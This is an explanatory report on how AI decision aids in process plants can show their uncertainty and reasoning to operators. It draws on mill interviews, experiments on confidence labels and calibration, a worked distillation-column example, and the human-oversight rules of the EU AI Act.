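Ljungberg and Kjellberg studied a decision that operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill in Sweden make regularly. To produce brighter paper, the operators add a bleaching chemical called dithionite to the pulp. The storage towers still contain unbleached pulp, and bleached pulp takes 3 to 14 hours to replace it, depending on how full the towers are. Operators estimate the time from a fixed table, which they call a recipe.

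Operators start early on purpose because starting too late is much worse. If they start too late, the pulp isn't bright enough to sell and production may have to stop. Starting too early wastes dithionite, but they can correct pulp that is too bright with a little dye. A forecast could reduce the waste, but its uncertainty matters as much as its central value. With a forecast of eight hours give or take one, an operator might start nine hours ahead, but if it were give or take three, 11 hours would be safer.

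The two students, who worked with ABB's research centre, interviewed six Holmen operators and spent about half a day with a seventh at a Södra pulp mill. None of the six used a predictive system. The experienced operators often departed from the recipe when they thought it was wrong, and discussed harder decisions with colleagues. Newer operators followed the recipe or asked someone senior. One said it felt safe to know that it was "not your own head on the line," so following the recipe reduced his risk of being blamed as well as his uncertainty.

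The operators told the students they would want a predictive system to show its confidence and the inputs behind each prediction. One wanted to see whether its reasoning matched his. This is a reasonable way to check a strange recommendation, but it could also lead operators to accept a wrong forecast because it matches their own mistake. They disagreed about whether the system should show its past accuracy. One would take predictions "with a pinch of salt" without it, while another thought it would give a false sense of security because conditions always change. The Södra operator said his mill had removed an earlier predictive system because its predictions were inaccurate.

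The students turned these answers, along with published research, into a prototype screen. It showed a brightness forecast as a solid line with a blur around it, and a confidence score of 42% with a gauge. Operators could hover over an icon to read the reasons for the uncertainty. Cards along the top listed the model's inputs, a separate view compared past predictions with outcomes, and a what-if tool let operators change an input, such as the volume of pulp, and see how the forecast changed. Blur is a slightly odd choice, because circular symbols worked better in the study the students cite for it, but they judged blur to be more intuitive.

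Four operators from another shift tried the prototype while thinking aloud. Most understood the blur as the range where the outcome might fall, but one did not understand the colours around the curve. Most read the 42% as the probability that the prediction would match the outcome, and the students count this reading as correct. But a brightness forecast hardly ever matches exactly, so the figure means little unless the screen shows how close counts as a match. One operator similarly said he couldn't tell much from the number without context. Another thought a forecast with 42% confidence was more reliable than the mill's current method, although he had seen no figures comparing the two.

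These four valued past accuracy, which had divided the first group, among the most useful features. But one operator distrusted the whole idea because the mill seldom calibrates its sensors, and no confidence score calculated from those sensors would reveal that problem. Another had little experience of bleaching and said he would have to rely on the system. He is the most likely to follow a bad forecast, and a list of inputs he couldn't judge would help him the least.

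The final guidelines were:

1. Base the design on the operators' context, experience, needs and tasks.
2. Reduce mental load and clutter.
3. Show how certain or confident the system is.
4. Explain predictions clearly.
5. Show past performance.
6. Let operators run what-if analyses.

The second guideline conflicts with the next four, which each add something to the screen. To address this, the prototype hid explanations behind icons and showed past accuracy in a separate view. But operators wanted to compare predictions with outcomes in a single view, so this compromise may need more work.

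An earlier list also included advice to present both positive and negative outcomes, to counter the effect of wording described above. The students dropped this advice because many of the ten designers, researchers and students in workshops at ABB could not turn it into a design, and because no operator had asked for it. Neither reason shows that operators are immune to the effect, since people seldom ask for protection from a bias they haven't noticed.

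The four operators also rated the display on a scale from −2 to +2. It averaged 0.9 for usefulness, 1.0 for satisfaction and 0.67 for comprehensibility and trustworthiness. One operator gave negative ratings throughout. If the standard deviations in the thesis describe the spread among the four people, none of these averages differs significantly from zero. More importantly, the ratings measure opinion, and the students did not count how often operators accepted right forecasts or rejected wrong ones. The thesis therefore does not have enough evidence for its claim that the display "supports appropriate reliance".

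### What construction experts asked for and what they used

*Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which ten building professionals had to predict the cost of one phase of a renovation project. They were given a decision aid that displayed optimistic, moderate and pessimistic cost scenarios. The experiment recorded both the information people asked for and the information they acted on, since the two can differ.

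Each expert used the aid with and without reliability indicators. The indicators gave a score for the whole scenario and for each cost figure, and an explanation on request. The scores reflected who or what had supplied the data, how recent it was, and whether the contract set a penalty. The researchers varied the data's reliability between high, mixed and low.

| What the ten experts did | Without indicators | With indicators |
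|---|---|---|
| Made no estimate | 6 | 2 |
| Chose the moderate scenario | 4 | 4 |
| Chose a scenario according to its reliability | 0 | 4 |

Several experts said they needed information about progress on the building site, and some also wanted a timeline or detailed spatial data. The indicators supplied none of this, yet four people who had refused to give an estimate without them were willing to give one with them. Two experts who wanted to work from the underlying facts refused both times. The four who changed their minds may have learned something useful about the quality of the data, or seeing a score may have made limited facts feel sufficient. The researchers measured confidence in the estimates but not their accuracy, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

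The experts rated how much they wanted each level of detail, giving median scores out of 5 of 5 for the explanations, 4.5 for the scores for individual figures and 4 for the overall score. With the indicators, average confidence rose from 1.6 to 2.4 out of 5, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Perceived usefulness rose significantly, from 2.7 to 3.8, and so did the rating of the system's competence. But Fröhlich and colleagues made 11 such questionnaire comparisons with only ten people, so the two significant results are weaker evidence than they appear.

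The experts gave the source of the data a median weight of 60%, and how recent it was 30%. A process plant could show the equivalent, such as which thermometer a forecast depends on and when someone last calibrated it. That would at least partly address the Holmen operator's complaint about sensors. Operators would need to see this information at a glance, though, because during a process upset they can't search through data the way a cost planner can.

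### One forecast on two screens

An invented example from the distillation column brings several of these formats together. The temperature at the base of the column is 118°C and rising, and the column trips at 125°C. The same software could present its forecast in either of these ways:

| | Point forecast | Forecast with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in 10 minutes | 122°C | 122°C, 90% range 118–126°C |
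| Trip limit | 125°C | 125°C, inside the range |
| Reason | None | Feed changed 40 minutes ago, few similar cases in the data |
| Time left to act | None | Cut steam within about 4 minutes |

The first screen shows a margin of 3°C. If the temperature keeps rising at 0.4°C a minute, it will reach the limit in 17.5 minutes. A steam cut takes about 5 minutes to work, so the operator seems to have more than 12 minutes to finish a phone call and look at the trends.

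On the second screen, the upper edge of the range rises twice as fast, from 118°C to 126°C in ten minutes. It reaches the limit after

$$\frac{125-118}{0.8} = 8.75 \text{ minutes},$$

which leaves less than 4 minutes to cut the steam. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the temperature will be above the limit in ten minutes is about 11%. Many operators would find "11% chance of a trip" easier to use than the range, since it refers to the event they want to prevent. A small steam cut costs little and a trip stops production, so acting at once is probably right even though the column will most likely be fine.

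The reason helps the operator decide what to do next and how far to trust the range. If a noisy thermometer had caused the wide range, the operator would need to check the neighbouring one. Here the cause is a recent feed change, and a 90% range can be too narrow in such conditions. Past accuracy would help if it came from similar conditions. If the range had contained the true temperature after only 14 of the last 20 feed changes, the operator would know that 126°C was a fairly optimistic upper limit.

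All this takes longer to read than a single number, and operators don't need it when the plant is running steadily. The software could show just the trend line until the upper edge of the range reaches the trip limit, and then add the rest. In *When Interfaces Adapt*, a thesis that draws on interviews with eight oil and gas operators, Öberg (2026) warns that too much information can increase mental load and too little can harm situation awareness. She recommends limited, predictable changes to the screen rather than a layout that keeps rearranging itself. The range, the reason and the time left should therefore always appear in the same place, so that an operator with 4 minutes to act doesn't lose time looking for them.

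## Does showing uncertainty help operators rely on AI correctly?

An operator can fully understand a confidence score and still make no better decisions with it. The score helps only if it separates good advice from bad and the operator does better than the decision aid when the score is low.

Suppose an AI aid for a distillation column makes 1,000 recommendations and labels 800 of them "high confidence" and 200 "low confidence". The high-confidence recommendations are right 95% of the time, and the low-confidence ones 60%. The operator can follow every recommendation, or follow only the high-confidence ones and decide the other 200 cases alone.

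| What the operator does | Correct, high confidence (of 800) | Correct, low confidence (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Decides low-confidence cases alone, 80% right | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Decides low-confidence cases alone, 60% right | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Decides low-confidence cases alone, 80% right, but the labels are random | 704 | 160 | 864 |

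The gain in correct decisions is the number of low-confidence cases multiplied by the difference between the operator's accuracy and the aid's, which in the second row is 200 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 40. In the third row the operator does extra work but gains no correct decisions. In the last row the aid is right 88% of the time under either label, so the operator loses 16 correct decisions by replacing its advice with their own slightly less accurate judgement.

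The baseline in these comparisons is an operator who follows every recommendation. An operator who already checks each one has less accuracy to gain from the labels but could save time on high-confidence cases. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement between the experiments below.

### Pilots, doctors and mixed results

The classic result in favour of showing confidence is a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing using an automated aid. Some pilots saw a graph of the aid's confidence, updated case by case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, report that the pilots who saw the graph were less prone to automation bias.

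The aid's confidence was unusually informative. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If there are two options, someone who always does the opposite of the low-confidence advice will be right 75% of the time. Many pilots simply rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant they also rejected it when it was right. Few plants would keep an aid that was wrong three-quarters of the time when its confidence was low, so the benefit may be smaller with a more ordinary aid.

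More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic recommendations with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts improved participants' understanding of the AI and eased their mental load, and a statistical analysis linked both effects to more appropriate reliance.

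Jaki and colleagues conclude that showing a moderate amount of uncertainty information works best, partly because a large amount did not make the system seem more transparent. But perceived transparency was not significantly linked to appropriate reliance in their analysis, so this is a weak reason to prefer the moderate version. The advice not to overload people is still sensible for a control room.

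*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores led to better calibrated trust but did not significantly improve performance. This can easily happen if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. Like the operator in the third row of the table, they would then correctly doubt the advice but have nothing better to replace it with.

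Holstein and colleagues report that uncertainty information significantly improved performance in all three experiments by Marusich and colleagues. However, in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich and colleagues explain that they used the known correct answers to produce the uncertainty estimates. They did this to make sure that participants saw well-calibrated estimates, and they say the method isn't meant for real use. The experiments therefore show what people can do with very good estimates, but a plant would have to produce its estimates without the answers.

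### An experiment with uninhabited vehicles

The strongest evidence against confidence labels comes from Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment. Its 131 undergraduate participants each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two uninhabited vehicles. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weigh these by importance, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its proposal or choose the other vehicle, and then found out which was correct.

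For 67 of the participants, each recommendation also had a confidence label. The label was "highly confident" in half of the missions, where the Recommender was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" in the other half, where it was right 60% of the time. The researchers told these participants what the labels meant. All participants used a basic display for 100 missions and a fuller display for the other 100. The fuller display showed how the Recommender had calculated its scores.

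| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display, no labels | 85% | 72% | 81.8% |
| Basic display, labels | 87% | 72% | 83.3% |
| Fuller display, no labels | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |
| Fuller display, labels | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |

(The last column follows from the other two and the Recommender's 75% accuracy.) The fuller display clearly helped, but the labels made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability ratings.

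Participants did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was labelled highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was labelled only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. The lower-confidence label therefore made them more sceptical of both right and wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out.

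The confidence labels may also have had little room to improve accuracy because participants were already checking nearly every recommendation. They had averaged about 83% in practice missions without the Recommender. On the "somewhat confident" missions, they made about 82% correct decisions while the Recommender was correct on only 60%, so they were evidently solving these missions themselves. On the "highly confident" missions, they made about 88% correct decisions. Accepting every recommendation on those missions would have given them 90%, raising their accuracy over all missions by less than one percentage point.

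Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions like these, gives a more exact picture. It separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong, called sensitivity or $d'$, from how ready they are to accept advice in general, called bias or $c$. A negative $c$ means a leaning towards acceptance. If the aid is right in a share $r$ of cases and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best bias is

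$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

| | $d'$ | Observed $c$ | Best $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident", right 60% of the time | 1.87 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| "Highly confident", right 90% of the time | 1.80 | −0.53 | −1.22 |

Participants responded almost perfectly to the low label but were too cautious about the high one. With the best bias, they would have made about 92% correct decisions on the "highly confident" missions, but would have caught only about 37% of the wrong advice instead of 64%. These figures are rough because they are calculated from group averages as if those described one person. In a plant, accepting wrong advice and doubting correct advice are seldom equally serious mistakes, and an operator may well be right to check a few too many confident recommendations if one bad steam change can flood the column.

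### Would a busier operator benefit more?

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms improved performance in experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues, in which participants were also doing a second task by hand. With less time to verify each alarm, participants may have depended more on information about how likely it was to be correct.

In the column example, suppose the operator has time to check only 200 of the 1,000 recommendations and does no better than the aid on the high-confidence ones. If they chose the 200 at random, about 40 would be low-confidence, and they would gain 8 correct decisions, for a total of 888. If they used the labels to choose, they would gain the full 40 correct decisions, for a total of 920. An operator with time to check everything could find most of the errors without labels.

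A study by Bartlett and McCarley also fits this explanation. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, using an aid that displayed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. They had no second task, and none of the formats improved their use of the aid.

It is only a suggestion, because the experiments differ in other ways. McGuirl and Sarter's aid had a much larger gap between its confidence levels, and an alarm is a different kind of advice from a choice of vehicle. Being busy could also make the labels less useful. An operator with no time to check low-confidence advice may reject all of it, as many of the pilots did, including the advice that is correct. Researchers would have to vary both the second task and the labels in the same experiment to settle this, which Tatasciore and colleagues propose as future work.

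The proportion of low-confidence labels could also matter. In the vehicle experiment, half the recommendations were only "somewhat confident", so participants had to be on their guard about half the time. On a steady column, a low-confidence label might appear once or twice a shift and stand out more. But an operator who has seen only high-confidence labels for a week might have stopped checking them.

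### When the scores are wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in Zhang's study were more likely to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. This is sensible if the scores are accurate. Two experiments examined what happens when they aren't.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 online volunteers to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of volunteers, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

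In a second experiment with another 126 volunteers, the researchers told each group whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned whether they had been right after each of ten practice photographs, and they learned how accurate they and the AI had been at the end of practice.

| | Underconfident (average score 60%) | Well calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
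|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Noticed that the scores were off, no warning | 29% | – | 26% |
| Noticed that the scores were off, with warning and feedback | 76% | – | 74% |

Unaided people were right about 65% of the time, so the well-calibrated group probably ended up near 77%, better than either the people or the AI alone. An error of only ten points in the average score removed around 40% of that benefit for the other groups. Overconfident scores led to more over-reliance, and underconfident scores to more under-reliance. Nearly three-quarters of the people shown inaccurate scores did not notice anything wrong with them.

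The warnings made most people aware that the scores were off, but their decisions hardly improved. In the overconfident group, over-reliance fell, but under-reliance rose enough to cancel most of the benefit. Li and colleagues found that people who distrusted the scores also came to distrust the AI's answers, even though its accuracy had not changed.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. Anyone who took the example literally would have overcorrected. This suggests that plant engineers should correct the scores before operators see them. A note in the manual that the aid "tends to be overconfident" leaves operators to adjust the scores in their heads during an upset, without knowing by how much.

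Both experiments show that good scores are better than bad ones, but neither included a group that saw no scores, so they do not show that good scores are better than none.

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. A simulated AI, which was right on 10 of them, then offered its answer with high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

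This apparently dramatic difference depends on an unusual definition of "calibrated". Fregosi and colleagues counted a case as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Even a system that is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense is wrong in 10% of the cases it scores at 90%, and they would count those cases as miscalibrated. They were therefore comparing confidence labels that happened to match whether the AI was right with labels that happened not to, and it would be surprising if the matching labels did not help more.

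The experiment is more interesting as a test of how strongly people follow confidence labels. Of the 15 puzzles labelled high or low confidence, the label pointed the right way in 8 and the wrong way in 7, so it was almost uninformative over the session, but people still followed it. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they switched. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), whereas calibration made only a small difference (2.21 against 2.09).

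The puzzles appeared in a fixed order, and each had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference between the conditions could come from the puzzles themselves. There was a small gain even with misleading labels, but people in a pilot test solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so bad advice had few right answers to turn into wrong ones. Experienced operators perform much better unaided, so bad advice could do more harm to their results.

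### Does the reason for the uncertainty matter?

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). In each of two experiments, 80 online volunteers estimated house prices, then saw a price range from an AI and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the middle of the range:

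$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

If someone first estimates \$300,000, the midpoint of the AI's range is \$400,000, and the person settles on \$350,000, the weight of advice is 0.5.

In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", after a tutorial and a test on the term's meaning. Both groups moved less towards the AI as its ranges widened. When a participant's first estimate fell outside a very wide range (90% either way), the weight was about 0.57 for data uncertainty and 0.42 for knowledge uncertainty, according to the researchers' statistical model. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

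The second experiment compared people who saw only the overall range with people who also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for the two kinds of uncertainty. Average weight of advice was almost the same, 0.48 and 0.45. Among those who saw the ratings, it fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and in the latter case people typically ignored the AI completely. In an exploratory analysis, people rejected highly uncertain advice outright somewhat more often when they saw the separate ratings.

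Operators may still need to know why a forecast is uncertain. In the first experiment, the AI's error rose with the stated uncertainty whichever name the researchers gave it, so people were right to treat the two kinds alike. They could also respond only by changing how far they moved their estimate. On the column, a noisy thermometer and an unfamiliar feed call for different checks, and an experiment with house prices cannot show whether knowing the reason would help an operator choose the right one.

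People also moved much less towards the AI's estimate when their own first estimate already lay inside its range, which is probably the more important finding for a control room. They seem to have taken the range as confirmation, but a wide range contains almost any reasonable guess. In the earlier example, with a range of 118 to 126°C and a trip at 125°C, an operator who expected 119°C might feel reassured even though the range also includes the trip temperature. Showing the chance of a trip should make this mistake less likely.

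Research on language models also suggests that it matters what the uncertainty is about. Holstein and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers worked more efficiently when the system highlighted the parts of its code that were likely to be wrong. Highlighting the parts where the model had been uncertain while generating the text brought no benefit. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of improving people's reliance on a language model, and found that highlighting uncertainty had the least effect and worsened people's impressions of the system. Likewise, a warning that "the temperature may exceed the trip limit" is more useful to an operator than a measure of the model's internal uncertainty.

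### Showing the aid's reasoning instead

In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display showed which conditions the Recommender had used and how much each had changed its scores. With it, people accepted 91% of the right advice instead of 85% and reported a slightly lower workload. When no confidence labels were present, they also decided about a second faster, even though the extra information could have slowed them down.

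However, the fuller display did not help people catch wrong advice. They rejected 73% of it, compared with 72% with the basic display. This is surprising because the fuller display made the Recommender's mistakes visible. If the Recommender had missed a storm on the route, the storm's symbol was absent from its graph, and if it had miscalculated the effect, participants could compare its number with the correct one elsewhere on the screen. They could have found nearly all the errors this way, but apparently didn't look closely enough.

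Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found a similar pattern when they tested 193 people on a comparable task. Half worked with an aid that was reliable 65% of the time and half with one that was reliable 90% of the time. People rejected more good advice from the less reliable aid, but displaying the aid's detailed calculations removed this difference. They also accepted more bad advice from the more reliable aid, and the display did not reduce this difference. Gegoff and colleagues think people may check an aid less when it has a good record, in which case they would not read a better display of its reasoning.

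Transparency seems to work well against under-reliance but poorly against over-reliance, which it might even make worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a more transparent display led people to reject less of the wrong advice. Explanations carry similar risks. Fregosi and colleagues describe research in which an explanation made wrong advice look reliable, and other research in which a misleading explanation caused people to dismiss correct advice.

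A display could do more to direct attention to the possible error. Operators of the column can easily skim past a list of the aid's inputs. A line that says "the aid assumes thermometer 7 is correct; thermometers 6 and 8 disagree with it" would give them something specific to check. It is uncertain whether they would make that check after a year of good advice, and the answer can't be inferred from either vehicle experiment.

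Tatasciore and colleagues say that studies with experts in realistic settings, including Skraaning and Jamieson's work on nuclear plant control, have generally supported the idea that transparency improves performance. They caution that experts often supervise automation and step in when needed, instead of judging one proposal after another, and that it is harder to change transparency in a realistic simulator without changing something else. They add that a more transparent design for the whole control room can change how the crew divides its work, with effects that a test of a single display would not reveal.

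### Judging before the advice appears

In Romeo and Conti's review, studies that compared deciding first with seeing the advice first gave mixed results. Li, Fregosi, Holstein and their colleagues did not compare the two, because all their participants decided first. Their experiments do show that people who decide first can still rely far too much on advice, since participants gave up answers they had just committed to when the advice was confident but wrong.

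A related approach is to help people without stating the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, this "implicit answer" made people better at keeping to their own correct judgements in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Of the three approaches tested, only a written warning about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance overall, and only on questions from the US law school admission test. A warning on every control room screen would probably lose its effect within days.

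In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced, motivated trivia players, who formed nine teams in two tournaments. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates, and then chose what to submit. Teams with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%.

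The confidence scores were almost useless when they mattered most. If a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's score did little better than chance at indicating which of them was right. This can happen even when scores are well calibrated overall. Suppose an aid gives a score of 90% to each of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator agrees | 900 | 860 | 96% |
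| Operator disagrees | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The score is exactly right on average, but an operator who follows the advice whenever the score is 90% will be wrong in 60 of the 100 disagreements. The average hides this problem because it includes the easy cases, where the operator would have done the same thing anyway. To find out whether its scores are useful, a plant should check them separately for the cases in which operators disagreed with the advice. This is simple in a simulator, because the instructor knows the right answer.

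Teams also missed correct suggestions more often, 64.5% of the time, when one of their two AI teammates repeated the team's wrong answer. Two decision aids in a control room could have the same effect, especially if both use the same faulty thermometer and it has also misled the operator.

Explanations helped most when they pointed to specific clues in the question; teams were then 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But people trusted features such as quotations, while different features, such as coherent reasoning, predicted whether the AI was right. This is a reason to base explanations in a plant on things the operator can check, such as a named instrument and its reading.

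### From volunteers to trained operators

None of the experiments in this section that collected original data on uncertainty took place in a plant, and most participants were students or online volunteers. Operators differ from them in ways that could make confidence scores either more or less useful.

Operators should gain more than students from seeing the aid's uncertainty in one respect. In the column example, the benefit came entirely from the operator doing better than the aid on low-confidence cases. A student who doubts a recommendation can often only guess, whereas an experienced operator knows the column, can call someone in the field, and can make a small change and watch the result. Operators with little experience of a task are closer to the student, and may learn from a low score only that they have to decide without the aid's help.

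The frequency of errors has the opposite effect. In the vehicle experiment, each participant saw the Recommender make 50 mistakes in about two hours, with feedback every time. An operator whose aid is right 99% of the time would need about 5,000 recommendations to see as many, and might never learn about some of them. Frequent reminders that the advice could be wrong may have made people in these experiments more alert than operators would be after a year with few errors.

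Practice could compensate for this if it includes enough mistakes. Gor and colleagues found that the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament rounds in which teams discussed the AI's suggestions. The tournaments also offer some evidence about AI that acts without asking. On other questions, the AI teammates could answer by themselves, and the team lost points if they were wrong. A team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, much as an operator can switch off an AI controller.

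The researchers estimate that muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they would have with perfect knowledge. Another 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions out of twenty. Teams judged the AI mainly by its recent answers, so they had usually lost points to a bad AI before they muted it. Operators of an AI controller would have to judge it by its recent moves in much the same way, but a wrong move on a distillation column is more serious than the loss of a few points.

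A plant could test its own displays on a training simulator. Suppose operators accept 50% of wrong recommendations with the current screen, and the company hopes an uncertainty display will cut this to 30%. The company would need about 90 wrong recommendations with each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. If each operator faced five of them among many right ones, the test would need 18 operators per screen, and in practice more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A single control room may not have that many operators, but a company with several plants would. The company would also have to count how many right recommendations the operators rejected.

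## What do laws and standards require of human oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, but it doesn't apply to any plant yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it by a year or more, rewrote the definition of a safety component and removed machinery from its direct scope. Even once Article 14 applies, most of the AI systems described so far would probably not count as high-risk if they ran in Europe.

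### Article 14 on the distillation column

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers are the companies that develop a system or have it developed. They can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the company that uses it. Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

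| Clause | The overseer must be able to | On the column |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which feeds the training data covered, and see when the column leaves that range |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that months of good advice make checking feel unnecessary |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "90%" means the chance of avoiding a trip or something else |
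| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a steam cut, or undo one |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Hand the steam valve back to the ordinary temperature loop |

The operator needs accuracy figures for each operating condition and a list of untested conditions, since an average accuracy figure would do little to satisfy clause (a).

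Clause (b) is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording without changing what operators do.

Clause (d) gives operators the power to stop the AI. Operators at Yokkaichi seem to have doubted they had this power, because they phoned to ask whether they could stop it. A plant could remove that doubt with a written rule that operators may stop the AI first and explain later. The power to "reverse" output has physical limits, since an operator can restore the old steam setting but can't recover product that has already gone off specification.

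Clause (e) mentions a "stop" button, which suits a press or a robot better than a column full of boiling liquid. If the AI controller stops and the steam valve stays where it was, the column may not be safe, so the stop has to pass control to something else. The right fallback can depend on the situation. For example, if too much reflux has cooled the trays of a flooding column, the ordinary temperature loop could add steam and make the flooding worse.

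### Which industrial systems are high-risk?

A system can become high-risk through its use in critical infrastructure or through the product it belongs to. The dates differ.

| Type of system | Example | What applies | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act) | AI that monitors water pressure to protect a public supply | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
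| Safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws (Annex I, Section A) | AI that limits the pressure in a vessel | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery (Annex I, Section B) | AI that stops a robot when someone comes near | Equivalent rules, to be added to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| None of these | Purity estimate, maintenance forecast | No oversight duty under Article 14 | – |

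According to the European Commission, the infrastructure category covers only critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It excludes refineries, chemical works and paper mills, however dangerous they are. The same safety software could therefore be high-risk under this category at a waterworks but not on a butadiene column.

Draft guidelines narrow the category further. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, to qualify, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only inform people or optimise performance. The Commission's example of a high-risk system is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An AI controller that only reduces the energy used to cool the same centre would probably not qualify.

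Under the amended Act, a product component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for performance optimisation or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of an AI system that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Its provider may describe it as an energy saver, but the draft guidelines treat it as a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion.

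The second test is hard to apply to a steam-saving controller on a column. Its vendor could argue that an independent trip would prevent any harm. But gas appliances normally have safety cut-offs too, which suggests that a backup may not be enough to avoid the classification. It is also unclear when software in a plant's control system counts as a component of the pressure vessel it controls. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions.

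An AI system can be high-risk even with a person in the loop, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, so the high-risk class can include decision aids as well as AI controllers. Some infrastructure systems can fall outside this class if they only do preparatory work, but Cuatrecasas notes that making a specific recommendation goes beyond preparatory work.

The Omnibus exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a vendor that sold its first learned safety monitor to a private water company in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new plant data counts as a significant change.

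### Machinery that learns

EU law treats robots, presses and pumps as machinery, but not the column itself. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, sets specific rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need outside assessment. The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a controller that keeps learning during operation, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose model was frozen before delivery.

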